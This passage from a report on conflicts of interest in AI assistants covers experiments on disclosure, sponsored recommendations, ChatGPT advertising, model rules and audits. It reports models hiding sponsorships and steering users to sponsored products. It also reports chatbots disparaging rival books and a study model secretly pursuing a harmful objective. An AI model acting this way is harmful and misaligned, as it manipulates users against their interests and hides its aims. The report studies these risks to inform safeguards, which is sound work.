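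However, some of the models' failures came from their own judgement rather than from obedience. The deployer had asked them to recommend payday lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit, and an expensive loan hardly seems necessary for someone who had just gambled away his life savings. No one had asked the models to conceal sponsorships, either. Developers can evidently change these behaviours, since Claude 4.5 Opus received the same prompt and almost never recommended the lenders.

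If a deployer learns from tests that its assistant fails to mention nine out of ten sponsorships, but keeps using the assistant and collecting the commissions, the omission becomes a question of loyalty under Lange's reasoning about known flaws.

### Bias that a prompt cannot reveal

All these experiments with sponsors put the conflict of interest in the prompt. A model trained to increase commission income could favour sellers who pay commission, whatever the prompt contained. Researchers who added and removed mentions of sponsorship could find no change and wrongly conclude that payment had no effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only prompting and that a company could also use training or adjust a model's internal workings directly.

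A stable preference for a brand would not prove such training either. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), three assistants kept recommending the same favourites regardless of the type of user or the wording of the question. In at least half the topics, all three put their preferred name in their top five more than 80% of the time. The cause could be the brand's quality, its prominence in the models' training text, or a payment, and an outsider could not tell which from the recommendations alone.

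The developer is better placed because it can compare versions of the model from before and after a stage of training. Suppose a version trained only on users' satisfaction recommends a certain hotel chain 22% of the time, and a version trained on satisfaction and commission recommends it 31% of the time. If the two versions are otherwise identical, the 9-point difference is the effect of the commission. Researchers without access to both versions could instead check whether an assistant started recommending the chain more often when a sponsorship contract began, while its recommendations of similar chains without contracts stayed level. That would be good evidence that the contract had influenced the assistant, though the chain might also have cut its prices that week.

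Live products are also harder to test because they may use memory, web search and several models at once, and their developers change them without notice. GPT-4o's sponsored rate was lower in the replication than Maier and colleagues had expected from the original study, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in between. A deployer can also favour a sponsor before the model is involved, by searching only the sellers that pay. The model might then recommend the best flight it received every time, and an auditor who tested only the model would find nothing wrong.

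## Experiments on whether people notice biased advice and whether disclosure protects them

Trust law lets a beneficiary consent to a conflict of interest once she knows the material facts. This remedy assumes that people can use what they learn, either by going elsewhere or by trusting the advice less. Psychologists tested that assumption with human advisers long before people shopped through chatbots, with discouraging results.

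### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. The estimators saw six jars of coins, each for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for guessing their values accurately. The advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion of each jar's value.

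In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, with a maximum of $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. In one of these two groups, estimators saw a disclosure of the conflict of interest in large bold type, directly under the adviser's suggestion.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
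|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates when the conflict was secret, and $7.10 above them when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions were $4 higher. Their guesses were therefore less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know. They also earned about a fifth less, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

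In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined two reasons why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers who expect the listener to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. Advisers may also feel that misleading the listener is fair once the listener has been warned.

Listeners find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer in a particular direction. Their answers still moved towards the figure, and the warning made no significant difference.

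The dissertation acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. Students tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, and the average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly that. That group's errors came from guesses scattered widely above and below the true values.

A second experiment, with 126 advisers and 135 estimators, avoided this problem. The estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, and each kept the same adviser throughout. When advisers with a conflict had to disclose it in their own handwriting, their average suggestion rose from about $236,000 to $255,000. Estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, which again wasn't enough to offset the increase. They earned $0.87 per house when the conflict was disclosed, $1.37 when it was secret, and $1.86 when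 there was none.

### Experiments in which disclosure helped

Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how far to discount the advice, such as institutional investors, but not most patients or home buyers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

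In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some participants saw disclosures in the chat window that named the model's manipulative tactics as they occurred, highlighted the wording, and explained the hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of participants who saw no disclosures.

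Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Smith and colleagues partly avoided this problem by making the model subtler after people in a pilot study noticed the manipulation without help. But participants still learned which sentences were manipulative and what the model was trying to achieve. A shop has little reason to explain its own assistant's manipulation in this way, and an outsider who wanted to do so would not know which sellers were paying.

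Vaguer warnings seem to do much less. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people warned that an assistant tended to flatter its users trusted it slightly less, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but the warnings had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A regulator who asked users only whether a label had made them more sceptical could therefore overestimate how well it protected them.

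### Advertising inside the answer

Two experiments from 2024 showed that people often miss advertising in a chatbot's replies. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. One group saw no advertisements, another saw unlabelled product placements, and a third saw the same kind of placements with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. About half of the 58 people in the labelled group did not notice the link, and at most four clicked it.

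Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements, but found the chatbot less trustworthy when the advertisements were labelled. A deployer that labelled its advertisements would therefore have looked worse than one that hid them. Participants did not buy anything, so the experiment cannot show whether the label changed what people would buy.

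Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, studied a hypothetical choice between two products. A shopping assistant built on GPT-4 steered one group towards one product and a comparison group towards the other. About 36% of participants would have switched products if the steering had gone the other way. The steering had a smaller but still significant effect on the 61% who noticed it.

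The most informative experiments so far are larger and involve a real reward. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

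| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded people while hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

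The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. Most of the low scores came from people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

Adding the label and the warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase, so the label may have helped. This comparison is also weaker than the others because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled version in February, with newly recruited participants. Even after a 12-point reduction, participants would still have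 made sponsored choices more than twice as often as those using the search page.

The chatbots' descriptions of the other books may partly explain this. They added caveats and warnings to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and often described the unsponsored books briefly and flatly. These two features were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, but the researchers did not vary them separately and so cannot show that they caused the choice. A label on the sponsored book gives readers a reason to doubt the praise for that book, but not the criticism of its rivals.

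Salvi and colleagues found that labelled chatbots promoted the sponsored books about as hard as unlabelled ones, whereas Cain's human advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed their conflict of interest. The chatbots did sometimes present the sponsorship as a sign of quality. A deployer could still produce the same exaggeration in a labelled assistant by adjusting it until its sales recovered.

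After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, in all three persuasive versions, including the labelled one.

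That result casts doubt on whether the label and the warning were enough for informed consent. If they had given people all the facts that mattered to them, learning the rest should have changed few minds. However, the researchers described the experiment as a study of manipulation, and some participants may have reacted to that word more than to any new fact about the book.

Some users may still accept advertising. In four experiments reported in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred assistants with advertisements and full features. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgements in *LLMAdBench* from people comparing answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. When the advertisement was labelled, people preferred it nearer the end of the answer. Both results concern visible advertisements, and accepting those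 is different from agreeing to let a seller's payment influence the advice.

### When the AI agent buys without showing the alternatives

The readers in the e-book experiment saw several books and made the final choice themselves. An AI agent that shops alone makes that choice for the user, so its deployer only needs the agent to pick the sponsored option and doesn't have to persuade the user. Most models picked the sponsored option in the flight-booking tests.

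Disclosure is also harder to act on after a purchase. An estimator who distrusts an adviser can lower her guess by a few dollars, but a user whose assistant has bought a kettle can only keep it, return it or search again, and searching is the work she wanted to avoid. If she learns that the seller of the $450 item pays the deployer, she still doesn't know that another seller offered it for $425.

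A deployer could label the purchase, list the options the agent rejected, or ask for approval before paying.

| Safeguard | What the user can learn | How a deployer could weaken it | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The seller pays the deployer | Have the assistant criticise unlabelled options | Salvi and colleagues found no significant drop in sponsored choices; about half of Tang and colleagues' participants missed the link |
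| List of rejected options | A cheaper or better offer existed | Leave the best rival off the list | Apparently none for sponsored purchases |
| Request for approval | The item and price, before payment | Show only one acceptable option | Apparently none for sponsored purchases |

Of the three, the list would probably help most, because it could address honest errors as well as conflicts of interest. Suppose the agent reports that it rejected the $425 offer because delivery would take two days longer. A user who is in no hurry can correct the guess without having to find out why the agent made it. Maier and colleagues tested a similar measure, a request for a table of flights, but only on models. People might not read such a list. In the pilot for Smith and colleagues' experiment, 12 people tried an interface with a detailed panel of everything it had detected, and they rarely used the panel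 because it held too much. Users might be more likely to read a list limited to the cheapest rejected offer and the reason for rejecting it.

A request for approval protects the user only if she can judge the purchase. If she set a limit of $500 and the agent asks whether to pay $450, she will probably agree. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on this kind of supervision, in which each participant used websites designed to trick visitors, doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator. This can test whether a supervisor notices a trap on the screen in front of her. In a sponsored purchase, however, the website may contain no trap, and the information she needs is on another site that the agent has already left.

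Asking a user to approve an AI agent's choice is more useful when the agent also labels sponsored offers and shows a short list of alternatives, because she then learns about the payment and the alternative while she can still refuse. An experiment could test this by giving an agent a sponsored offer and a cheaper equivalent, then randomly varying which of the three safeguards each person sees.

### What small stakes leave out

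Nobody in the e-book experiment spent their own money. Most participants preferred $1 to the book they had chosen, so few can have cared much about the choice, and people may be easier to steer when they care little. The researchers also asked them not to look the books up online, which ruled out an obvious defence, since someone buying a laptop, for example, would probably check the price elsewhere.

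Salvi and colleagues sponsored books at random and point out that a real advertiser would match products to the user, so the experiment could understate the effect. They also studied only one session, and trust in an assistant might grow over months of use or collapse after one bad purchase. Participants did not pay for the books, so the experiment cannot show how much extra they would have spent on a sponsored product when an equivalent one was cheaper.

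Higher stakes do not necessarily prevent AI advice from misleading people. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice lowered people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points when nothing was at stake and about 13 points when something was. But the stakes in such experiments are far below the price of a car or the value of a pension.

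People's opinions of an assistant are poor evidence of how it affects their choices. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that participants considered AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But the donations of participants advised by AI did not differ from those of people who had discussed the decision with another person or received no advice.

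Companies that run ads in their assistants can observe purchases people make with their own money. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) reports a 20-day experiment in Microsoft Copilot in which a new ad system raised ad revenue per thousand by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. Neither figure measures whether users knew what was sponsored or bought worse products as a result. To find out, Microsoft would have to compare what users with and without the new system paid for similar products and how often they returned them.

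## What developers promise and how deployed assistants earn money

Labels and warnings give users limited protection once an assistant has begun to favour a seller, so it matters what companies do about their conflicts of interest beforehand. Their actions can be sorted by Lange's three responses: eliminate the conflict, neutralise it so that it does not shape the company's judgment, or, if neither is possible, stop the activity.

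Correcting bad answers is not one of the three. If engineers train an assistant to flatter its users less, its answers improve, but for Lange the conflict remains because the company still profits from engagement, controls the training and will make its next decision under the same pressure.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an approach to advertising that involves all three responses. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, so no advertiser pays to reach them. Users of the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads, but OpenAI says it keeps them separate from the answers, which is an attempt to neutralise the conflict. It also stopped the activity in some areas, but only for the length of the test, by keeping ads away from subjects such as health and politics and from users it knew or predicted to be under 18.

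The ad-free plans may not eliminate the conflict. If one trained model serves everybody, a company that adjusted it to please advertisers would give the adjusted answers to paying users as well. A company funded by subscriptions also has an interest in renewals, which Lange counts as a conflict when it shapes how the assistant treats people.

### Where the money comes from

Advertising in ChatGPT grew quickly. OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them on 9 February with adults in the United States. By 11 August it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from 21 October, gives totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000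 advertisers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), Fortune reported that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in booked ad revenue for the year.

Microsoft and Google sold AI-powered ad placements before OpenAI did, and were already earning billions from them in January, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026).

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August, so $1 billion a year in ad revenue was less than a dollar per user, compared with the $96 a year that a Go subscriber in the United States pays. But the average understates the temptation to favor advertisers, because many users saw no ads and someone choosing a mortgage is probably worth far more to advertisers than someone checking a recipe.

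A commission on purchases puts more direct pressure on an assistant's advice. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* gives the example of Bob, who asks his AI agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. If the agent's provider earns commissions, the agent might choose a dishwasher that works but comes from the manufacturer that pays the most.

A company can in principle sell advertising space beside an assistant's answer without changing the answer. It earns a commission only if the user buys, and the recommendation leads to the purchase. When an AI agent shops alone, there may be no separate space for the paid option.

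A company could reduce the problem, but not remove it, by charging every seller the same rate. At 5%, the company earns $22.50 on the $450 item from the earlier example and $21.25 on the $425 item, so it still earns slightly more from the more expensive one. A flat fee of $20 per purchase removes that difference, but the company still earns nothing when the best advice is not to buy.

Companies also sell their own products. OpenAI lists consumer subscriptions, business products and usage-based access to its models as its other sources of income. A user on the Free plan who asks ChatGPT whether a paid assistant is worth the money is asking about something OpenAI sells.

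The fourth pressure is to increase the time users spend in the product. In Erickson's view, companies have structural incentives to pursue engagement and satisfaction in ways that challenge fiduciary duty in the short term. Advertising strengthens these incentives because longer conversations have room for more ads.

Ads could therefore make an assistant ask too many questions, whereas a commission can make it ask too few. In the earlier purchase example, the assistant proposed an item and bought nothing if the user said no. A question counted as a loss of 1 and a wrong purchase as a loss of 20, so asking was worthwhile when the chance of a mistake was above 5%. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to count the ad shown with each question as a gain of 0.5. The net loss from a question is then only 0.5, so the assistant will ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. If the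 ad counts as a gain of 1.5, the assistant will ask even when it is certain that the purchase is right.

### OpenAI's promise about answers

OpenAI set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The most important is "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience above revenue.

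Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the promise differently. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes him as saying that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you." That rules out selling influence to an advertiser, but the published principle is broader, because ads can influence answers without such a sale. For example, if staff discovered that answers about products carry more profitable ads and trained the model to mention products more often, advertising would change the answers without any advertiser paying to influence them.

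The promise responded to the worry that OpenAI's models could give priority to sponsored content in their replies. Reports of that possibility emerged in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The reports are a reason to check the promise, but they do not establish that ChatGPT ever favoured a sponsor.

OpenAI matches ads to the subject of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. In February, the company said that it would put the most relevant ad first when several advertisers matched. By October, it was describing a more elaborate system that uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several turns and then runs auctions for the ad space (summarised in Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack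 Selects And Serves Ads*).

The advertising system therefore has to receive information from the conversation. The promise about answers depends on no information from that system reaching the model, either while it writes or when OpenAI trains the next version. OpenAI mentions none of Lange's safeguards, such as separate teams and independent review, in its January principles or its February account of the test.

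Newer kinds of advertising are harder to separate from the assistant. In January, OpenAI planned to put ads at the bottom of answers and suggested that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), from October, shows ads with product pictures appearing while ChatGPT generates an image.

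Like a shop's own chatbot, an agent sponsored by a hotel shouldn't be expected to recommend a competing hotel. The danger is that a user may encounter it inside a product she trusts as her own adviser. A promise about ChatGPT's answers may not cover what the sponsored agent tells her. OpenAI would have to make the handover from ChatGPT to the sponsored agent very clear, since people often overlook "Sponsored" labels.

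Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, turn off personalisation and delete the data used for advertising. To avoid ads altogether, users of the Free plan have to accept fewer free messages a day, and Go subscribers, who already pay $8 a month in the United States, have to move to a more expensive plan.

These choices let people accept or refuse advertising, which is different from consenting to biased advice. There is no bias to consent to if OpenAI keeps its promise, but if it broke the promise through training, opting out of ads might not restore neutral answers.

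### What critics infer from the incentives

dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, published in June 2026 on the website of the Canadian policy group CIPPIC, expects the promise to fail. A business funded by users has to satisfy them just enough to keep them paying. A business funded by ads earns more by improving what it sells to advertisers, and it has to keep the service good only to the point where users would otherwise leave. dfewer thinks commercial influence would appear as ranking, framing, omission and small nudges that do not look like advertisements.

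The mechanism is plausible, and it fits the e-book experiment, in which chatbots promoted sponsored books partly by describing the others less favourably. But dfewer cites no case of an advertiser changing a ChatGPT answer. In the same article, dfewer predicts that OpenAI will sell user data to advertisers. OpenAI says it never sells this data and gives advertisers only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and dfewer offers no evidence to the contrary. The article's more careful point is that the subject of a private conversation reveals a lot about someone, even if the advertiser never reads the conversation.

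dfewer also says that OpenAI makes no commitment to keep its principles. That is not quite right. In January the company promised that it would "always offer a way to not see ads", and in February it listed independent answers among the things that would always remain true. It has made a commitment, but it wrote the terms itself.

An OpenAI executive, Samantha Jacobson, told an advertising conference in October 2026 that the company would protect consumer trust even at the expense of revenue. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* doubts this promise because of Facebook's history. Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission over its privacy promises in 2011, and a quiz app later harvested data on up to 87 million people. The comparison is a reason for caution about voluntary promises, but it can't establish what OpenAI will do. Digiday suggests judging the company by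 how it behaves when its $2.5 billion revenue target becomes harder to reach.

dfewer raises a related concern about Google, which has put search and advertising under the same senior leader. This is the reverse of the separation that Lange recommends. An organisation chart would not prove that answers are biased, but it would tell an outsider who has the power to overrule whom when revenue falls short.

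### Written rules for models

OpenAI also publishes rules for its models in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Several of the new examples concern honest errors in guessing what a user wants. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one in which the model compares job offers for someone who has said she values predictable hours. The model may use that preference, but it should state the assumption and let her correct it.

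*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, discusses another example. A user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, and an old order confirmation mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should mention the allergy to the user and ask before adding a note about it for the restaurant. thezvi agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, since someone with a severe peanut allergy would rarely order that dish from an unfamiliar restaurant.

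The Spec also deals with users who ask for something they may regret. If someone has told the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later simply asks for a lava cake, the model checks with her first. If she says she wants the cake anyway, the model orders it. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. OpenAI generally holds that the model can help people reflect but should not treat its prediction of what they might decide as a decision they have made. This makes the model more like a legal agent, who may warn his principal, than a trustee with discretion to refuse.

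Anyone can test rules like these by staging the conversation and reading the reply, but OpenAI's rule about revenue concerns the company's intentions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a section called "No other objectives", which commits OpenAI to intend to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. It says that such commitments go "beyond directly measurable model behavior" to what the company intends in training, so a user with a transcript of every conversation could still be unable to tell whether OpenAI had kept this one.

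In the same article, OpenAI also commits to never using system messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". The word "intentionally" narrows this commitment, because a company could adjust its assistant towards higher revenue for months and end up with answers that favour advertisers without ever intending that result. The SEC's rule for investment advisers is wider because it also covers interests that influence advice unconsciously.

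Companies also have interests other than revenue. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed three goals, one of which was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. This goal is legitimate and may explain why a model refuses some dangerous requests, but it could conflict with the interests of a user who wants help with a complaint against OpenAI.

In the same version, OpenAI said it aimed to give broad latitude to other businesses that build on its models, which it calls "developers" and this report would usually call deployers. It said it trusted that those who imposed overly restrictive rules on users would be less competitive. It encouraged these businesses to follow the transparency principles it applies to ChatGPT, but did not require them to. According to thezvi, the October 2026 revision left the order of authority among OpenAI, these businesses and users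 fundamentally unchanged.

Competition can punish a deployer whose assistant is obviously unhelpful. It does less to deter hidden favouritism, because users who don't notice it have no reason to leave. Most users of the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment didn't notice its favouritism. OpenAI's promises about advertising in ChatGPT therefore do little to reassure the customer of a booking site that runs on one of its models.

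Even for ChatGPT, the written rules describe an aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI said in October its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Its rival Anthropic has also published its principles, in a document called a constitution, which thezvi describes as relying more on character and virtue than on rules. Either kind of document can set out how a model should treat a user, but the company's managers still decide what to measure and reward in training.

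### Who checks the promise

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, that users seldom dismissed them, and that their relevance was improving. These findings are weak evidence that the answers are independent. In the experiments described earlier, people gave high ratings to replies that contained advertising they hadn't noticed. A low dismissal rate could mean that users find the ads acceptable or that many don't notice them.

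Advertisers want a different kind of check. In Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*, Dugan calls outside measurement "a natural step". It would confirm that real people saw an ad and that it appeared in suitable surroundings. In October OpenAI expanded its measurement tools and its partnerships for attribution, which links purchases to earlier ads. Advertisers who pay for these checks learn whether an ad worked, but not whether it affected the assistant's answer, which is what users need to know.

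In June, dfewer's list of open questions included auditing the answers and what independent verification would look like. Five months later, OpenAI gave four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the assessment, they can see versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, and training and evaluation data.

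An auditor would need much the same material to find out whether advertising had influenced a model's training. But the assessors' announced work concerns safety. Apollo, for instance, will look for models that might "covertly work against their developers' intentions". That test could easily miss a model that favoured advertisers because its developer had trained it to earn more, since the model would be doing what the developer rewarded. Transluce will examine what is missing from OpenAI's own evaluations of its models, which might allow it to raise questions about revenue.

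The assessors' independence is also in dispute. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves research team members and can choose which employees the teams speak to. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but these criticisms rest largely on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced themselves.

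Lange sets a higher standard for outsiders who review how a developer monitors harm to users. They should have no commercial relationship with the developer, access to its training data and its own cost estimates, and authority to publish what they find. The same conditions would suit an audit of advertising. Access to cost and revenue figures would be especially important, because a developer might claim it could not afford to separate the two sides of its business.

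Outsiders could test part of the promise without OpenAI's help. Researchers could open many similar Free accounts, randomly opt half of them out of ads, ask all of them the same questions about products, and count how often ChatGPT recommended brands that were advertising at the time. If those brands appear in 20% of answers when ads are off, 1,000 answers from each group would give a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points on the difference between the groups. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 12,300 answers from each group, and the opted-out accounts would take longer to produce them because they get fewer messages a day.

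This experiment could detect an advertising system that influences answers as the model writes them, but it would miss any influence from training if both groups use the same model. Researchers could look for that influence with the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for sponsorship contracts. However, a brand may start to advertise because it has launched a better product, which could also change the model's answers. OpenAI could rule out that explanation by delaying some campaigns at random, letting an outside auditor compare the brands that started early with those that started late, and repeating the comparison after each round of training.

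### Terms that leave the risk with the user

A company's advertising and its terms of service can give users very different impressions of their relationship with the company. OpenAI began its January announcement by saying that everyone could now have a "personal super-assistant", and told users that it optimised answers for them. Marks would treat such marketing as evidence that a company had taken on a fiduciary role, but after *Hopcraft* an English court might not.

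The lawyer Diana Stern distinguishes three positions that the provider of an AI agent can take in its terms. Consumer Reports described them after a workshop at Stanford in April 2025. A fiduciary accepts a duty of loyalty. A contractor accepts the duties listed in a particular agreement. A technology provider's position, as Consumer Reports paraphrases it, is "We just provide the tool; you bear all the risk". Consumer Reports adds that some current terms disclaim liability in this way.

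Under terms of the third kind, the user would bear the extra $25 on the $450 purchase whether the assistant had wrongly guessed that she was in a hurry or the seller had paid for the choice. A provider that followed trust law's approach to exculpatory clauses could instead limit its liability for reasonable guesses about the user but accept responsibility for any favouritism it was paid for.

Consumer Reports suggests that accepting a fiduciary's duties could attract customers who want an agent they can trust. This could work, but only if customers can recognise such an agent. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, candour about advertising made a chatbot seem less trustworthy.

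### Voluntary standards of loyalty

Consumer Reports' *Duty of Loyalty* is a more detailed standard for AI financial products. It requires them to make the consumer's financial interests their primary objective. A company must keep an inventory of its actual and potential conflicts of interest and disclose them when they are most relevant, not only when someone signs up. If it can't eliminate a conflict, the product must default to the option that is better for the consumer.

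The standard also covers training. The company must be able to show, from records of how it developed and adjusted the product, that it measured success mainly by consumers' financial results rather than by engagement, revenue or partners' satisfaction. If it learns that a feature systematically benefits the company at consumers' expense, it must promptly correct it, whatever the feature's commercial value. These conditions match Lange's concern with what a developer chooses to measure and with known flaws it leaves alone because they are profitable.

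Consumer Reports suggests regularly measuring users' financial well-being with an established scale, such as the CFPB's, and treating the score as a key measure of the company's performance. Managers could then weigh that score against revenue. But a user's score could rise because she got a better job or fall because her rent went up, so it would be a poor measure of any single recommendation.

The rule on payments has a similar limitation. A company may not accept money that would cause its product to favour the payer over equally suitable alternatives. Applying the rule requires showing that the payment would have this effect, which makes disloyalty difficult to prove. The strict rule for trustees avoids this problem because it requires showing only that the trustee had an unauthorised conflict. Consumer Reports' version permits more kinds of business but depends heavily on the quality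 of the company's records.

| Question | OpenAI on ads in ChatGPT | Consumer Reports' standard for AI financial products |
|---|---|---|
| Can payment change the answer? | No, according to OpenAI | Bars payments that would make the product favour the payer over equally suitable alternatives |
| Is payment shown? | OpenAI labels ads as sponsored and separates them from the answer | The company discloses each conflict when it is most relevant |
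| Can the user opt out? | Yes, by accepting fewer messages on the Free plan or by moving to an ad-free plan | Requires separate consent before the company uses personal data for other purposes |
| Who checks? | OpenAI reports its own measures of trust, and the outside assessors' announced work concerns safety | The company keeps a list of conflicts and records of what it trained the product to achieve |

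In both columns, much of the checking depends on records that the company itself holds. At the Stanford workshop, participants proposed independent audits of AI agents and trials in simulated markets. Consumer Reports had already argued, in *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, that an assessment should cover the company that operates the agent as well as the software. It lists five things that would need safeguards: the company's governance, the company's handling of data, the agent's instructions and tools, the agent's communication with other agents, and the agent's handling of identity and payments.

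Including governance makes sense, because an operator could sign a commission agreement after its agent had passed every test. If the operator's bylaws required it to put consumers first, the agreement would at least break an enforceable rule. Consumer Reports expects this kind of assurance to distinguish non-profit and public-interest agents in particular, since they have fewer investors to satisfy. But they still have to pay for computing, and a non-profit that relied on commissions would have the same conflict of interest as a company.

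The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which works with Consumer Reports on the Loyal Agents project, plans a handbook that grounds the duties of loyalty and care in business practices. It also plans to study which trustmarks, or seals of approval, work for consumers. A trustmark would spare users from interpreting a disclosure in the middle of a purchase, which most people do badly. Its value would depend on whether the issuer can inspect contracts and training records, retests the product after each update, and is willing to withdraw the mark from a company that pays for it.

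## How regulators and legislators treat automated agents with conflicts of interest

A regulator can demand contracts and training records that the issuer of a trustmark sees only if the company agrees to show them. The SEC has used that power on robo-advisers, services that use software to manage clients' investments. Their operators register as investment advisers and owe clients fiduciary duties, so these cases avoid the dispute over whether the deployer of an AI assistant is a fiduciary.

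The SEC settled with Schwab in 2022 and Betterment in 2023 over their automated investing services. Schwab's affiliate profited from the way the software invested clients' money. Most of Betterment's failures involved software that did less than the company had told clients it did.

### Schwab's cash holdings

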